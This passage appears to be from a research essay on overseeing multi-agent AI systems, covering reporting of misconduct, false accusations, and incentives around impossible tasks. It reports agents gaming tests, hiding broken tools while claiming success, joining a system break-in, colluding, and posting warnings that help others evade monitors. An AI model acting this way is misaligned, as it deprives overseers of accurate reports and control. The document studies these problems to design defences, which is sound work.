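In the July break-in at Hugging Face, some agents thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. One agent that noticed the breach wrote, "We can notify? No user." According to METR, agents that made such remarks didn't look for a way to report.

An agent may not send a warning even when it has a way to contact a person. Another July agent found usable email credentials and asked on the message board whether it could write to the owner of a dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. An agent with the same concern might not email a stranger to report a crime either, so it would need a channel it knows the overseer has approved.

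Asking agents for reports can make a large difference. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models small jobs such as checking a reservation. The source page contained a message to another AI. The message was either harmless or asked for something harmful, such as cancelling the booking and hiding the change. In half the sessions, the user's instructions included the sentence "Tell me if you encounter messages addressed to other AI agents."

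| Message | Reported without the request | Reported with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in plain text | 16 of 128 | 127 of 128 |
| Harmless, in plain text | 2 of 128 | 116 of 128 |
| Harmful, in a simple cipher | 0 of 128 | 70 of 128 |
| Harmless, in a simple cipher | 2 of 128 | 70 of 128 |

Some models failed to decode the cipher messages, and the provider's filter blocked many of Claude's responses, so the lower rates for the cipher don't show reluctance. The plain-text results suggest that "not my task" is a fairly easy problem to fix. But these agents lost nothing by reporting, whereas most of the July agents on the board hoped to benefit from the misconduct.

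Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, studied agents that had more to lose. Teams of three agents worked on coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass. In a third of the 420 teams, a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated. The instructions didn't ask agents to report cheating, but agents could mention it in their final report to the user.

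Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87–97% of cases, compared with 0–20% for the other five models. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the teammate's message, so we can't infer from its silence whether it was willing to report. The Claude agents also never cheated, while the others cheated in 77–100% of these runs. An agent that has cheated may prefer not to draw attention to cheating. Leniency might change that, but the experiment didn't offer any.

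Some teams also learned that a human auditor would read their chat. This had no reliable effect on reporting. In those teams, 31% of agents mentioned the cheating, compared with 29% in the others. Knowing about the auditor did roughly double the share of agents that posted about their own tasks, from 3.2% to 6.3%, although the instructions forbade such posts. Across all the teams, 12 of the 68 posts addressed the team lead, so some agents may have used the chat to reach a person. Agents rarely confronted the cheating teammate in the chat. Most of those that objected told only the user, and a private report also makes retaliation harder.

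### When reports are false

The teammate in that experiment had admitted cheating, so the results don't show how often agents make false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for handling reports when some are false. The scores below are for groups that include the badly trained agents. A score of 1 means a rule was no better than chance at removing violators rather than compliant agents, and higher scores are better.

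| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Have a small model check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove reporters whose reports fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters whose reports fail the check did worse than chance in the chatbot game. Honest agents sometimes make mistakes, and so does the model that checks them. But when the researchers told the bad agents to misuse reports, this rule did best in all three games. The overseer's choice therefore depends on whether it expects mostly mistakes or deliberate lies. If it doesn't know, growing penalties seem safest, since that rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and type of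 bad agent.

Under that rule, a false report costs the reporter influence instead of its place in the game. If v is the number of a reporter's accurate reports and P is its accumulated penalty, its reports carry a weight of

**(2 + v) / (3 + v + P)**

A new reporter starts with a weight of 2/3. If its first false report adds 3 to P, its weight falls to 1/3, and it needs six accurate reports to return to 2/3. A second false report adds 6 more, and recovering from both takes 18 accurate reports, so an agent can't keep its influence for long by mixing true reports with false ones.

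This works only if a reporter can't start again under a new name, as agents on the July board could. An overseer that runs all the agents can prevent that by assigning their identities.

False accusations can do damage even if the overseer imposes no penalty. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about agents that respond to a false accusation by damaging correct work. An overseer can reduce this risk by checking a report before telling the accused agent about it, which also helps protect the informer.

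### Accepting that a task is impossible

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets in its benchmark, which the July agents were attempting, are impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent stuck on one of these targets has little to lose by cheating, and an agent that cheats can use warnings about the grader.

Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and an agent earns a points for correctly showing that its task is impossible. If cheating has a chance s of producing a pass and otherwise earns nothing, honesty is better when

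**a > s**

If a is 0, cheating is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success, but if a is 0.8, it has to succeed more than 80% of the time. Agents that stop cheating for this reason also gain nothing from a warning.

Agents may give up on hard tasks they could have solved. If the overseer wrongly accepts half of all false claims that a task is impossible, giving up earns 0.4 points on average. An agent would then abandon any task it had less than a 40% chance of solving. If the overseer accepts only 5% of false claims, that threshold falls to 4%. The overseer can measure its error rate by including tasks it knows are solvable.

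The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and Stein (2026) identified a pattern of activity inside three models that grows stronger as a task goes badly. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, it rose over the turns before an agent cheated, and weakening it moderately reduced cheating in one of the models, Qwen. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop might weaken this pattern too, but they didn't test that.

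A teammate's example can also reduce cheating. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, some teams had a scripted teammate that left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. The cheating rate was 55.7% with this teammate, compared with 62.9% with a silent one. Most of the difference came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rate fell from 78% to 45%. For models that always or never cheated, rates had little room to change, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't read the message.

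*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Every agent had instructions to write "ABORT and explain why" if it couldn't complete the task as specified. Since every condition included this option, comparing the conditions can't show how much cheating it prevents. To find out, researchers would need to offer the option to only half the agents and give both groups a shared board. If hopeless tasks create the demand for warnings, agents with the option should post fewer warnings.

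The overseer would also have to give agents real credit for admitting failure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents facing broken tools or missing files hid the problem and reported success. If a false claim of success scores better than an honest admission, permission to admit failure won't change much.

### Separating agents and mixing models

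An agent gains nothing by warning if no other agent can receive the warning, so separating agents removes the problem as long as they stay separated. The separation failed in July because the agents shared a service for installing software. Separated agents also can't see and report what the others do, so an overseer that isolates its agents has to rely more on its own checks.

Another option is to mix models from different developers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* cites research by Keppo and colleagues (2025) in which language-model agents colluded less in larger groups with more varied algorithms. Mixing could also reduce warnings by lowering w if agents favour copies of themselves, but it would leave w unchanged if w comes from a shared reward.

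Mixing different models may do more to increase reporting. Suppose each of ten copies of a model has a 5% chance of reporting misconduct. The chance that at least one reports is about 40% if they decide independently, but it could be as low as 5% if they all reason alike. Replacing one copy with a model that reports 90% of the time raises the chance to at least 90%. However, the others might guess which agent informed on them, so that model would need more protection.

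There is little direct evidence. Ozer and colleagues also ran 60 teams that mixed models from three companies. The cheating rate was 60% with a silent teammate, 65% with an honest one and 72% with one that cheated. An honest teammate didn't seem to reduce cheating, but there were too few teams to conclude much. Using several models from the same developer may add little variety, since both OpenAI models on the July board took part in the attack.

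Who can impose such rules depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems where several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can set every score and choose where reports go. Several organisations would have to agree on who receives reports and whether an informer's own developer will honour a promise of leniency. The people running a public site such as the German wiki have no say over agents' scores.

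### Keeping the warnings people want

Penalising warnings can also suppress useful ones. Suppose 2% of the warnings on a board help agents avoid oversight, and the rest concern crashes, outside attackers or other shared dangers. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful warnings and mistakes 5% of the useful ones for harmful. Out of 1,000 warnings, it penalises 18 harmful ones and 49 useful ones, so 73% of the penalties fall on agents that posted warnings the overseer wanted.

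With the earlier penalty of 11.5 units, that 5% error rate adds about 0.58 units to the 0.5 units it takes to write each useful warning, more than doubling the total.

Penalising the misconduct that the warning protects is usually safer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which simple pricing algorithms lost reward when their prices rose above the market average. Collusion fell close to zero as the penalty increased, and nobody had to identify an agreement between the algorithms.

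Individual scoring creates a similar problem even without a penalty. If w is 0, an agent won't give up 0.5 units to send a crash warning that would save ten others 1 unit each. The overseer can restore the incentive by awarding slightly more than 0.5 units for a useful warning posted in a place it can read. This encourages crash warnings without rewarding agents when others avoid its checks.
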